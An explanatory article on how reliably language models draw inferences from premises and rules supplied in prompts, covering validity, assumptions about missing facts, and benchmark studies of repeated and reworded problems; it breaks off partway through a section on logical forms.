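# How reliably language models reason from the premises and instructions they are given

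## Premises, instructions and what counts as a correct inference

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. The text that a user or a company gives it is the prompt. Suppose the prompt is this:

> Every parcel over 20 kilograms travels by road. The parcel for Oslo weighs 26 kilograms. Does the parcel for Oslo travel by road?

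The first two sentences are premises, which are statements the prompt tells the model to take as given. The first is also a supplied rule, a general rule that the model is meant to apply regardless of what it learned in training about how parcels travel. "The parcel for Oslo travels by road" is the conclusion, and the step from the premises to the conclusion is an inference.

A model can give that conclusion at once, or it can first write out the steps (26 is more than 20, so the rule covers this parcel, so it goes by road). Steps written out before the answer are called a chain of thought. A reasoning model is one that its developers have trained to produce a long chain of thought before answering. In a long chain of thought, the model explores alternatives and checks intermediate steps, so it spends more computation on each question, according to the survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*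 (2026). Reasoning models became mainstream in the year after January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and their performance depends partly on how much computation goes into each answer. Many therefore have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers. The same model can perform quite differently at different settings, so a test result is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

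People steer models mostly by writing facts and rules into prompts, and those rules control a model's behaviour only as far as the model infers correctly from them. For example, a shop may paste its refund policy into the prompt of its customer-service assistant, or a programmer may list the folders that an automated assistant must leave alone. The refund policy does not mention the particular kettle that a customer wants to return, so the model has to work out what the policy requires for it.

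Some instructions need hardly any inference. "Reply in 100 words" asks for a format, and anyone can check the result by counting. "Refund only unopened goods, unless the item is faulty" requires more inference. If a customer has an opened kettle that leaks, the model has to recognize that the exception applies and that a refund is due. A model can be good at word counts and bad at exceptions, or the reverse, so how reliably it reasons should be judged by cases like the refund.

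### Entailment, validity and soundness

Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. An argument is valid if its premises entail its conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines validity by form, calling an argument valid when no argument of the same form could lead from true premises to a false conclusion. A sound argument is a valid argument whose premises are all true.

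A valid argument can have a false conclusion. The philosopher James Pryor gives an example in *Vocabulary Describing Arguments*: if the moon consists of green cheese, cows jump over it; the moon does consist of green cheese; therefore, cows jump over the moon. The inference is correct, but the premise that the moon consists of green cheese is false. Validity guarantees a true conclusion only when all the premises are true.

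When a prompt asks what follows from its premises, the standard is validity. Given the two cheese premises, the correct answer is that cows jump over the moon, and a reply about lunar geology doesn't answer the question. The parcel company needs the model to reason this way because its road rule has to hold for its own parcels, even if most carriers in the training text would have sent them by air. A user who asks whether the conclusion is *true* is also asking about soundness, which the model needs facts from outside the prompt to judge.

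Logicians have a standard way of making "must be true" precise. Take every possible situation in which all the premises hold, and check whether the conclusion holds in each. If it does, the argument is valid, which they write

$$\alpha_1, \ldots, \alpha_n \models \beta$$

with the premises on the left and the conclusion on the right. A single situation with true premises and a false conclusion is enough to refute it. What counts as "possible" needs some care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* discusses the argument "this is water, therefore this is H₂O". If water is necessarily H₂O, the premise cannot be true while the conclusion is false, and yet the argument seems far from deductively valid. The link comes from chemistry, and the premise contains no chemistry. A model that makes this step has used something that the prompt did not supply. Often that is harmless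 and even wanted, but it is a different thing from inferring.

### Unstated facts: false or unknown

Most prompts leave things out, and the right answer can depend on how the model should treat the gaps. Stenning and van Lambalgen (2008), in *Human Reasoning and Cognitive Science*, compare a train timetable with a telephone directory. A passenger who finds no 9:10 train in the timetable rightly concludes that there is none. Someone who can't find a neighbour in the directory should not conclude that the neighbour has no telephone, since the number may be unlisted. Even the timetable is complete only for some purposes, because trains that are out of service also pass through, as a trainspotter knows.

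The passenger makes the closed-world assumption, under which anything that the premises neither state nor entail counts as false. Under the open-world assumption it counts as unknown. Researchers who build reasoning tests have to choose one or the other. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, a system that answers questions from facts and rules in plain English, made a version of their data for each. A sample problem of theirs includes these sentences:

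- Charlie is blue. Charlie is big. Erin is young. Dave is white.
- Anyone who is blue is kind. Kind people are young.
- Anyone who is young and not kind is big.
- Anyone who is big and young is quiet.

With nothing else to go on, the two assumptions give these answers:

| Question | Open world | Closed world |
|---|---|---|
| Is Charlie quiet? | true | true |
| Is Dave quiet? | unknown | false |
| Is Erin quiet? | unknown | true |

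Charlie's case needs no assumption about gaps. He is blue, so he is kind, so he is young, and since he is also big, he is quiet. For Dave, the closed-world assumption changes "unknown" to "false", as expected. For Erin, it leads to a positive conclusion. No sentence makes her kind, so in a closed world she is not kind. Since she is young and not kind, she is big, and since she is big and young, she is quiet.

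The Erin example also shows why closed-world conclusions are provisional. If we add the premise that she is blue, it follows that she is kind, nothing implies that she is big any longer, and the answer changes to false. Under the definition of validity above, an extra premise never cancels a conclusion that already followed. Logicians call reasoning nonmonotonic when an extra premise can do so.

Real records are usually complete about some things and patchy about others, so the closed-world assumption should apply only where they are complete. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026), a set of test problems about missing information, includes an example from software. A service may go into production when it has passed its unit tests (automatic checks on small pieces of code) and has deployment approval. The model must decide whether Service F may go into production, given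 a prompt that states that it has passed its unit tests but contains nothing about approval.

The premises and instructions determine the correct answer through checks made in a fixed order. A statement is true if it is among the given facts or appears when the rules are applied until they yield nothing new. If it does not appear and the prompt explicitly denies it, it is false. If neither check settles the answer, it depends on the assumption about missing information. In an open world the answer is "unknown", and in a closed world it is "false". In a locally closed world it is "false" for the kinds of fact that the prompt declares complete and "unknown" for the rest.

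For Service F, this determines whether to ask someone for more information or refuse the deployment. The local version can also lead to a wrong inference. Suppose the prompt declares its list of approvals complete, but not its list of services that may deploy. Service F then has no approval, but it doesn't follow that F may not deploy, because the rule gives one sufficient condition for deploying and leaves open whether there are others. Most people who write such a rule probably mean "only when", and a model that reads it that way has arguably understood the author better than a literal reading would. However, choosing that reading is a matter of interpreting the rule, which comes before any deduction from it.

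### Working out what the premises mean, and what follows

Stenning and van Lambalgen call this prior judgement reasoning *to* an interpretation, which means working out what the sentences are about and what kind of reasoning they require. They distinguish it from reasoning *from* an interpretation, which is deriving what follows once that is settled. They criticise experimenters in the psychology of reasoning for tending to look only at the derivation, as if the words alone settled the interpretation.

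What counts as a correct inference depends on how the reader interprets the premises. When a story opens with a butcher, a baker, a candlestick maker and a body on the village green, readers assume there are at least three tradespeople, though nothing in the text guarantees this. This is called a credulous reading, in which readers use general knowledge to find the one situation the storyteller has in mind. *Semantic interpretation as computation in nonmonotonic logic* (2005) treats this as a listener's normal attitude. When the same material is presented as a dry list (some woman is a butcher, some woman is a baker, some woman is a candlestick maker), it looks like a logic puzzle. Readers then become sceptical, using only the explicit premises and accepting only what holds in every arrangement that fits them. One woman might follow all three trades, so the premises guarantee only one person.

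Both attitudes can be appropriate. Stenning and van Lambalgen mention a Dutch murder trial in which the prosecutor argued that a nurse must have caused several deaths because she alone was present each time. The defence replied that faulty morphine pumps could also have caused them. The prosecutor had reasoned to the most plausible story, and the defence added to the situations the court had to consider.

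Stenning and van Lambalgen's most telling case comes from the psychologist Sylvia Scribner's work with the Kpelle of Liberia. She told people without schooling that all Kpelle men are rice farmers and that Mr Smith is not a rice farmer, then asked whether Mr Smith is a Kpelle man. The textbook answer is no, but people declined to give it because they did not know Mr Smith. One explanation is that they had not understood that they should answer from the premises alone. Stenning and van Lambalgen argue instead that someone who hears "all Kpelle men are rice farmers" as a rule that allows exceptions, and does not know whether Mr Smith is one, is right not to answer. On that reading, people reasoned correctly and disagreed with the experimenter only about what the first premise meant.

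Achourioti, Fugard and Stenning (2014) argue in *The empirical study of norms is just what we are missing* that a reasoner's goals determine which standard applies: classical logic for a mathematical proof or certain kinds of dispute, and a logic that tolerates exceptions for telling a story. The same inference can therefore be valid in formal logic but not in everyday reasoning, or the reverse. A person who has adopted a goal can still fail by its standard, but a tester who never states the standard cannot tell a bad derivation from a different reading. Belardinelli and colleagues address this by writing the rule for missing facts into each prompt. This makes a different reading a much less likely explanation for a wrong answer, though a model can misread that rule too.

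A language model can misread its premises or reason badly from premises it has understood, and both failures can produce the same wrong answer. For example, a model might wrongly refuse a refund under a policy that allows refunds within 30 days of delivery. It may have misread the policy and counted correctly from the order date, or it may have understood the policy and miscounted the days. Clearer wording would probably fix the misreading but do little for the miscounting. This distinction describes what the task requires, and doesn't imply that a model interprets and then infers in two separate operations.

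### What a correct answer can rest on

A correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. Suppose a prompt states that all whales are mammals and that all mammals breathe air, then asks whether whales breathe air. A model could answer yes because the premises entail it. It could also ignore the premises and answer yes because its training text contained thousands of sentences about whales coming up to breathe. Or it could answer yes because the question looks like a textbook syllogism, a type of problem whose answer is usually yes.

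In this example, the premises in the prompt, knowledge from training and resemblance to a familiar problem all lead to the same word. In other prompts, they lead to different answers. The premises that all whales are fish and all fish have gills entail that whales have gills, which contradicts knowledge from training. The question "Which weighs more, a kilogram of feathers or two kilograms of lead?" closely resembles an old riddle whose answer is "neither", and a model that relies on the resemblance will get it wrong. An expectation that a model brings from training, whether about whales or riddles, is a prior. Priors are usually useful, but they become a problem when they conflict with the prompt. Because priors and prompts so often agree, a test has to create a conflict deliberately to show which one the model was using.

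The premises themselves can also allow a shortcut to the right answer. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) describe a line of people to models, one neighbouring pair at a time and in shuffled order (for example, that Amy is in front of Bob). They then ask whether the person at one end stands in front of the person at the other. A model can answer by linking all the pairs into a chain. But the person at the very front appears in only one premise, which places her in front of somebody, so a program could answer correctly by finding that one sentence, however long the line is. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this shortcut and accept that a correct answer about a line of a thousand people may take far fewer than a thousand steps.

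They conclude more generally that a single accuracy figure mixes language understanding, memorisation, shortcuts and reasoning. The usual definitions of failure do not separate these either. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey of the field, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) count a response as a failure when it departs significantly from expected logical coherence, relevance to the context or factual correctness. These criteria can conflict when a model reasons from supplied premises. For example, "whales have gills" is logically coherent with the fish premises but factually wrong. Song, Han and Goodman also distinguish outright failures from apparent successes that disappear when someone changes a detail of the problem, and this distinction is more useful here.

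A tester can look for that kind of instability by repeating or rewording a problem and scoring the answers together. If a model gets "Amy is in front of Bob" right and "Bob is behind Amy" wrong, its first answer was not based on the relation that both sentences express. Jiang and Zhai caution that even then, a tester cannot tell from the two answers whether the model misread the second sentence or read it correctly and made a mistake afterwards.

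## Measuring reliability with repeated trials and reworded problems

Counting a model's mistakes requires problems whose answers are beyond dispute. Testers usually get them by having a program work out the answer before it writes the problem. For example, the program makes up a queue in which Dan stands in front of Amy, Amy in front of Ruth, and Ruth in front of Bob. An exact procedure uses this order to determine whether Dan is in front of Bob. The program then uses templates to write one English sentence for each neighbouring pair, shuffles the sentences, and adds the question. Nobody has to read the English to produce the answer key, so the key can't contain a reader's mistakes.

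The method also works for rules. The program draws facts and rules at random, applies the rules until they yield nothing new, and generates a question about whether some statement is among the results. Early examples are RuleTaker (2020), ProofWriter (2021) and PrOntoQA (2023). Jiang and Zhai note that such generators let the tester control the structure or depth of each problem. The tester can generate a thousand two-step problems and a thousand ten-step ones and compare the error rates.

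A program can also write new problems for every test. This guards against contamination, which happens when test questions get into a model's training data, so that the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. However, the training data can still include the program's templates and thousands of its older problems.

Jiang and Zhai trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on ordering problems like the queue above, phrased with various pairs of words but never with "in front of" and "behind". After supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate correct answers, it scored 100% on the wordings it had trained on. On "in front of" and "behind", it scored between 54.5% and 56.4%, depending on the training data, compared with 55.6% before this training and 50% for guessing. A tester who looked only at the trained wordings would have concluded that the model had mastered ordering.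 Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers that it produces itself, raised the score on "in front of" and "behind" to 81.2%.

Testers who can't generate endless problems can keep a fixed set private, but a question is no longer entirely private once they send it to a company's model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to make results on proprietary test sets more trustworthy.

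### Several attempts at the same question

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. Testers therefore ask a question repeatedly and report up to three numbers. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is right. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and pass^k is the chance that all k are. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

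$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

The choice between pass@k and pass^k depends on whether anyone can recognize a right answer. A programmer who can run ten candidate programs and keep one that works cares about pass@10. A shop whose assistant decides refunds gets one decision per customer, usually unchecked, so it cares about pass^k, where k is the number of customers.

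Pass^k and pass@k can differ widely. At 98% per independent attempt, the chance of sixteen correct answers in a row is $0.98^{16}$, or about 72%, while the chance of at least one correct answer in sixteen is practically 100%. (The same multiplication determines horizon length, the number of steps a model can carry out before an error-free run becomes unlikely.) Now suppose a model answers a question six times and gets it right five times. Pass@1 is then about 83%. Only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of the six answers leave out the wrong one, so the estimate of pass^4 is a third. The estimate of pass@4 is 100%, because any four answers include a right one.

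Real attempts are not independent in the way the formula assumes, mainly because some questions are harder for a model than others. Imagine two models that both average 98% over a hundred questions. One has a 98% chance on every question. The other always gets 96 of them right and tosses a coin on the remaining four. Over sixteen attempts at each question, the first model gets about 72 questions right every time and the second gets 96. In general, if $p_i$ is the chance of success on question $i$, then

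$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{\,k} \;\ge\; \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Big)^{k},$$

so raising an average score to the power $k$ gives a floor for pass^k, and often quite a pessimistic one. To find out the real figure, someone has to repeat the questions.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study from November 2026, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variants that keep its logic but change the wording, the objects or the layout, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers each of the four prompts correctly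 four times.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Under the sixteen-answer rule, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, and Faisal puts its single-try accuracy at 97.8%. Sixteen independent attempts at that rate would all succeed only about 70% of the time, so Astra's 92.4% means that its errors are concentrated in a small number of families. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

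The questions behind these percentages are not a fair sample of easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The models, tested in May and June 2026, were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. This is a sensible way to find weak spots and avoid questions that every model already answers perfectly, but the same models would presumably score higher than 85.8% on everyday simple questions. Individual human raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt, though at least three out of four got each original question right.

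*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 of the 544 prompts include an image and that errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31% and miscounted objects for 23%. More reasoning before the answer helped much less with images than with text. The overall figure mostly reflects how reliably models perceive images. Only a small part of the exam tests whether a model follows written premises: 8 families that require it to manipulate symbols strictly by rule, and 13 that give it strict formatting instructions or prohibitions.

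The exam's main contribution is that it both repeats and varies its questions. A model could pass a test that only repeated its questions by giving the same lucky answer every time. With variants, the model also has to answer correctly when the question changes.

### Older tests with changed numbers, order and detail

Changing only the numbers in a problem can greatly change how often a model solves it. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, tested models on the "Alice in Wonderland" problem, which says how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, since Alice is his sister too. They used four sets of small numbers and posed the problem at least 30 times for each set and type of prompt. GPT-4 was right almost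 every time with one set and almost never with another. Over all four sets, GPT-4 averaged 48%, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4o 59%. Most other models of that generation scored well below 40%, and several never got it right.

Nezhurina and colleagues tested whether the models failed because they couldn't handle the numbers or the family relations. They kept the problem's opening but asked how many girls there are in total, which has the same correct answer, and the large swings in accuracy disappeared. So the models could add one to a small number and work out that Alice is a girl, but they didn't reliably see that the original question required both. Taking a majority vote over many attempts wouldn't have helped, since the most common answer was wrong on the sets of numbers where the models did badly.

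The riddle is also one of the better case studies of contamination. Nezhurina and colleagues published it in May 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, solved it nearly every time. It did as well when Bob replaced Alice, but its score collapsed on a very similar, still unpublished version that included both. A month leaves little time for a riddle to enter a model's training data, so this alone is weak evidence. The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the original riddle and got the same pattern, with high scores on the Alice and Bob versions and poor ones on the version with both. Contamination could therefore have produced Claude's results, though the experiment doesn't establish that it did.

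Reasoning models generally did better. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59%, which is surprisingly low for a model that scored 97% on a standard set of much harder mathematics problems. The scores of OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied only slightly and averaged above 70% over three versions of the problem. Nezhurina and colleagues couldn't rule out contamination for those two models, and they tested no model from 2026.

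Researchers still disagree about how general the problem was. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned school mathematics questions into templates and varied them. Jiang and Zhai cite the paper as evidence of systematic drops in performance under controlled changes. Nezhurina and colleagues say that strong models such as GPT-4o handled the variations well, and that the paper offers no conclusive evidence of a breakdown in them. Other work from the period tested details that should make no difference. Shi and colleagues reported in 2023 that irrelevant context easily distracts language models, and Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that the order of the premises affects the models' reasoning.

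The best evidence about premise order for newer models comes from Jiang and Zhai, who found that reshuffling the premises changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points. This is weak evidence that order doesn't matter, because the premises were already in random order. Replacing one random order with another should hardly change average accuracy, even for a model that does much better with sorted premises. GPT-5.4's accuracy on these randomly ordered problems is more informative. At medium reasoning effort or above, it got nearly all of them right with up to 1,024 names, so extra reasoning makes up for any difficulty that random order causes it.

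In the same study, irrelevant sentences still affected GPT-5-mini's answers, although its average accuracy barely changed. Adding statements about unrelated people turned 14.8% of its answers from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would occur even if a tester asked the identical question twice, because the model samples its answers.

### One ordering problem in two wordings

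The main idea of Jiang and Zhai's study is to follow individual problems from one version to another, as in that comparison. Each problem is a shuffled line like the queue above, with between 4 and 1,024 people, and the question is about the two at the ends. The model gets each problem twice. For the second version, a program replaces some sentences of the type "Amy is in front of Bob" with "Bob is behind Amy" and shuffles everything again, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. There are 200 such pairs at each of nine sizes, with "yes" and "no" correct equally often.

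Every pair has one of three outcomes. The model gets both versions right, gets both wrong, or gets exactly one right. If the shares of these outcomes are $R$, $D$ and $U$, then

$$R + D + U = 1, \qquad \text{average accuracy} = R + \tfrac{U}{2}, \qquad \text{agreement} = R + D.$$

Average accuracy gives half credit for pairs in which the answer depended on the wording, and agreement gives full credit for pairs in which the model was wrong both times. A model that always says "yes" agrees with itself perfectly and gets half of the pairs right in both versions. A model that guesses "yes" or "no" at random gets a quarter of them right in both. The share of pairs a model gets right in both versions is hard to interpret without these two baselines.

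Jiang and Zhai first tested six models with little or no reasoning before the answer. With 4 people in line, GPT-4.1 got 97.0% of pairs right in both versions. With 1,024 people, its accuracy on the original wording was 77.5%, but it got only 56.8% of pairs right in both versions, slightly more than a model that always says "yes" would get. It got 32.7% right in just one version, so for about a third of the pairs, its answer depended on wording that should make no difference. It got the remaining tenth or so wrong in both.

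Smaller models had this difficulty much earlier. Across all problem sizes, GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the original wording and 72.0% on the other, but it got only 54.6% of the problems right in both. It solved 278 problems only in the original wording and 314 only in the other, so its behaviour was less stable than the two similar scores suggest.

The choice of words also mattered. When Jiang and Zhai changed "in front of" and "behind" to "left" and "right" and kept the same hidden orders, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original version fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, and it answered "yes" to 78% of the questions although "yes" was correct for only half. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose from 81.4% to 86.2%. The ranking of these models therefore depends on which pair of words the tester chooses.

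Reasoning before the answer removed most of these errors. Jiang and Zhai ran GPT-5.4 at four settings of reasoning effort on identical prompts:

| People in the line | Reasoning effort | Right, original wording | Right, second wording | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1,024 | none | 77.1% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| 4 to 1,024 | low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.0% |
| 4 to 1,024 | medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
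| 4 to 1,024 | high | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| 2,048 | none | 67.0% | 67.5% | 60.5% |
| 2,048 | low | 64.5% | 53.0% | 82.5% |
| 2,048 | medium | 85.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |
| 2,048 | high | 94.0% | 65.0% | 67.0% |

On problems with up to 1,024 people, the model at high effort is about as close to perfect as a test of this size can show. At 2,048 people, it scores 94.0% on the original wording and 65.0% on the second, with roughly 63% of pairs right in both. None of these answers was cut short, so the model had not run out of room. But Jiang and Zhai also changed how they worded and arranged the problems at this size, so the drop can't be attributed to length alone. Running the 1,024-person test with the new arrangement would have helped separate the effects of these changes from the effect of length.

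The row for low effort at 2,048 shows why agreement can mislead. The model gave the same answer to both versions 82.5% of the time, more than at any other setting for that size, but its accuracy was close to chance. It mostly gave one default answer. Jiang and Zhai correct for the agreement that repeating a default answer would produce by itself, and the corrected score is 0.05 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

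In all of these tests, a model could take the shortcut mentioned earlier and answer from the single sentence about the person at the front. GPT-5.4's success with 1,024 people therefore doesn't show that it can link a thousand premises. The failures are more serious, since a model gave different answers to equivalent questions even though the shortcut was available. But they could come from losing track of a sentence in a very long prompt as easily as from bad reasoning.

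### The car wash and the missing constraint

In the ordering test, a good model gives the same answer twice. A tester can also change a problem so that the right answer changes, and check whether the model's answer changes with it. This catches a failure that rewording misses, in which a model answers the original problem and its reworded versions correctly but keeps giving the same answer after it stops being right.

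In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Four chat assistants recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. In a follow-up on 53 models, only five consistently gave the right answer. Even those five may not have understood the problem, because, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk*, a model that simply treats driving as the safe choice would also answer "drive". Asking whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card helps distinguish the two explanations. Nothing in this version requires the car, so a model that still answers "drive" was probably not responding to that requirement in the original question.

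The paper's latest version includes a direct test of this idea. Li and colleagues measured how strongly seven open models favoured "walk" over "drive" at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. If a model treated the car's presence as decisive, distance would not affect its answer. In all seven models, the preference for walking faded with distance along much the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop, and the need for the car only shifted that curve towards driving. Six of the models still said "walk" for the car wash at short range. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly said "drive" because it started out closer to driving, with only a weak preference for walking even when the errand was coffee 10 metres away.

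Li and colleagues then built 100 pairs of everyday decisions. In one version of each pair, an unstated requirement makes the more cautious or laborious option correct. The other version changes a word or two to remove the requirement (for example, a couch becomes a lamp), so the easy option is correct. They kept a scenario only if at least four out of five human raters agreed on the right choice. This and similar rules eliminated 41 of 141 candidates. Ten models answered each question seven times at their default reasoning settings. The table gives some of the results.

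| | Cautious option when required | Cautious option when not required | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 points |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 points |

Only the difference in the last column measures whether a model responds to the requirement. A model that always picks the cautious option would score 100% in the first column and zero in the last. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first of the ten models by the first column but fourth by the difference. All ten made more mistakes by applying a requirement that wasn't there than by missing one that was, so a test that only included questions with the requirement would have made every model look more reliable than it is. The human scores are also somewhat inflated, because the same ratings were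 used to decide which questions to keep.

The original failure may not have gone away. Models chose correctly 73% of the time when an object had to be at the destination, as with the car, compared with 92% to 100% for other requirements. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires fitted, the average model said to drive in only 46% of its answers. These were the models available in July 2026, and none of them is among the leaders on Humanity's First Exam. The car wash question's fame may also have helped newer models answer it, but would improve their paired score less, since a memorised "drive" is the wrong answer to the gift-card version.

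Paired questions also change the conclusions about attempted fixes. An instruction to list the necessary conditions before answering seemed to help Llama 4 Scout on an earlier test of 500 prompts, raising the share it answered correctly all ten times from 51.2% to 57.8%. But all of the gain came from prompts without a requirement. On prompts with a requirement, which the instruction was meant to help with, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. When Li and colleagues tried three such instructions on four models with the new pairs, only one of the twelve combinations gave a statistically reliable improvement, of about 4 points.

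Unlike the parcel problem, the car wash problem has a requirement that comes from common knowledge rather than the prompt, but the same lesson about testing applies. If every case in a test of a refund assistant calls for a refusal, an assistant that refuses everyone gets a perfect score. Tests of the content effect, in which believable sentences influence a model's judgement of validity, compare matched arguments for the same reason.

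### Failures that come from the test

As models approach 100% accuracy, mistakes in the tests begin to matter. If a model answers 98% of questions correctly and the answer key is wrong for 1%, about a third of the answers marked wrong are actually right. Scores that require several right answers in a row make this worse, because one wrong key in a family of four prompts causes every model that reasons correctly to fail the whole family.

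Computed answer keys reduce the danger but can't remove it. The procedure may contain a bug, or the program may produce an unsolvable problem, as happened with some River Crossing puzzles in a well-known 2025 test. The English wording can also allow a reading that the program doesn't account for. The Alice riddle has its intended answer only if all the siblings share both parents, and Nezhurina and colleagues added a sentence to the version about friends to remove any such ambiguity.

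When models answer in free text, another language model often grades the answers, and its grading can be badly wrong. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade a sample of 480 answers, using a note for each scenario that described the hidden requirement. The note was accurate for the version with the requirement, and the grader made no mistakes there. For the version without it, the grader still enforced the requirement and marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. With only the question, the correct answer and the response, the same grader made no mistakes on any of the 480. A researcher who used the first method would have reported a severe reasoning failure in models that had answered correctly.

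Grading can also err by giving credit for a correct answer reached through entirely wrong reasoning. Nezhurina and colleagues found such answers among the weaker models on the Alice riddle and corrected those cases by hand.

Other false failures come from answers that a program can't read or that the model never finishes. Jiang and Zhai let Qwen3.5-27B reason for up to 24,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) on each ordering problem. When it finished, it was right 100.0% of the time on the original wording and 99.6% on the second. When they counted unfinished answers as wrong, the figures were 87.0% and 79.1%. Unfinished answers are failures for someone who depends on the model within that limit, but they aren't evidence that its inferences are wrong, and a larger budget might well fix them. Jiang and Zhai recommend reporting accuracy both ways, which seems right, because a reader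 who sees only the 79.1% would look for a logical error.

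## Drawing one conclusion: conditionals, negation, quantifiers and later exceptions

Most rules in prompts depend on a few small words, such as "if", "or", "not", "all" and "some". To apply a rule, a model has to identify which conclusions these words allow. Testers can check this with arguments of only a few steps, where a model has little chance to lose track of a premise.

### The basic forms

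Suppose a company's rule is "If a parcel weighs over 20 kilograms, it travels by road". The "if" part is the antecedent and the rest is the consequent. A second premise can affirm or deny either one, which gives the four forms that *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) uses to test models:

| Form | Second premise | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | It weighs over 20 kilograms. | It travels by road. | yes |
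| Modus tollens | It does not travel by road. | It does not weigh over 20 kilograms. | yes |
| Affirming the consequent | It travels by road. | It weighs over 20 kilograms. | no |
| Denying the antecedent | It does not weigh over 20 kilograms. | It does not travel by road. | no |

The last two arguments are invalid because lighter parcels may travel by road too. They are tempting because people often use "if" to mean "only if", as in the earlier rule about deploying software. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the "only if" reading as a pragmatic inference, which listeners add to the sentence's literal meaning.

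The basic inference with "or" is elimination. If a parcel is in Oslo or Bergen, and it is not in Bergen, then it is in Oslo.

"All", "some" and "no" relate one class of things to another. If all couriers are employees and no employees are under 18, then no couriers are under 18. If some couriers are students and all couriers are employees, then some students are employees. But if some employees are couriers and some employees are students, it doesn't follow that any courier is a student, since they may be different employees. (Arguments of this type are syllogisms, and the believability of their conclusions can also sway a model.)

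Older models made mistakes on many of these forms. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B all accepted one example of denying the antecedent as valid. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, may not be attempting valid inference. *Position* (2025), a paper about how to evaluate such models, gave them premises like "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner", then a second premise that led to either a valid or an invalid conclusion. It argues that both kinds of conclusion were by-products of the same language patterns.

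Negation combined with "or" was also hard. Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues, in *There's No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs*, tested models on problems that take at most three steps. One example has these premises:

- Alice is not judgmental or Alice is sincere.
- Alice is judgmental or Alice is timid.
- Alice is not timid.

Some problems require a chain of inferences, such as "Since Alice is not timid, she is judgmental, and therefore she is sincere." When GPT-4o answered such problems directly, its accuracy on three-step problems was between 51% and 77%, depending on the test set, compared with 50% for guessing. Writing out its reasoning improved its accuracy on shorter problems, but lowered it on three-step problems in two of the three test sets. The early reasoning model o3-mini scored between 98% and 100% at every length.

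Ariyani and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 of these problems. It then scored at least 97% on all three sets, but its accuracy fell by up to 14% when the simple facts, such as "Alice is not timid", came first. It also fell when some of the premises were repeated. So training on a form of inference doesn't guarantee that a model can apply it when the premises are presented slightly differently.

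### Accuracy by logical structure

To find out what still makes deduction hard, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QMFOL*, wrote a program that can change one feature of a problem and leave the others fixed. The features are the number of rules in the chain, the number of "and"s and "or"s, the correct answer, the number of irrelevant rules, and the topic. Here is a small problem of the same type:

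- Every student who passed the exam and finished the project qualifies.
- Every student who qualifies gets a degree or a certificate.
- Every student passed the exam.
- No student gets a certificate.

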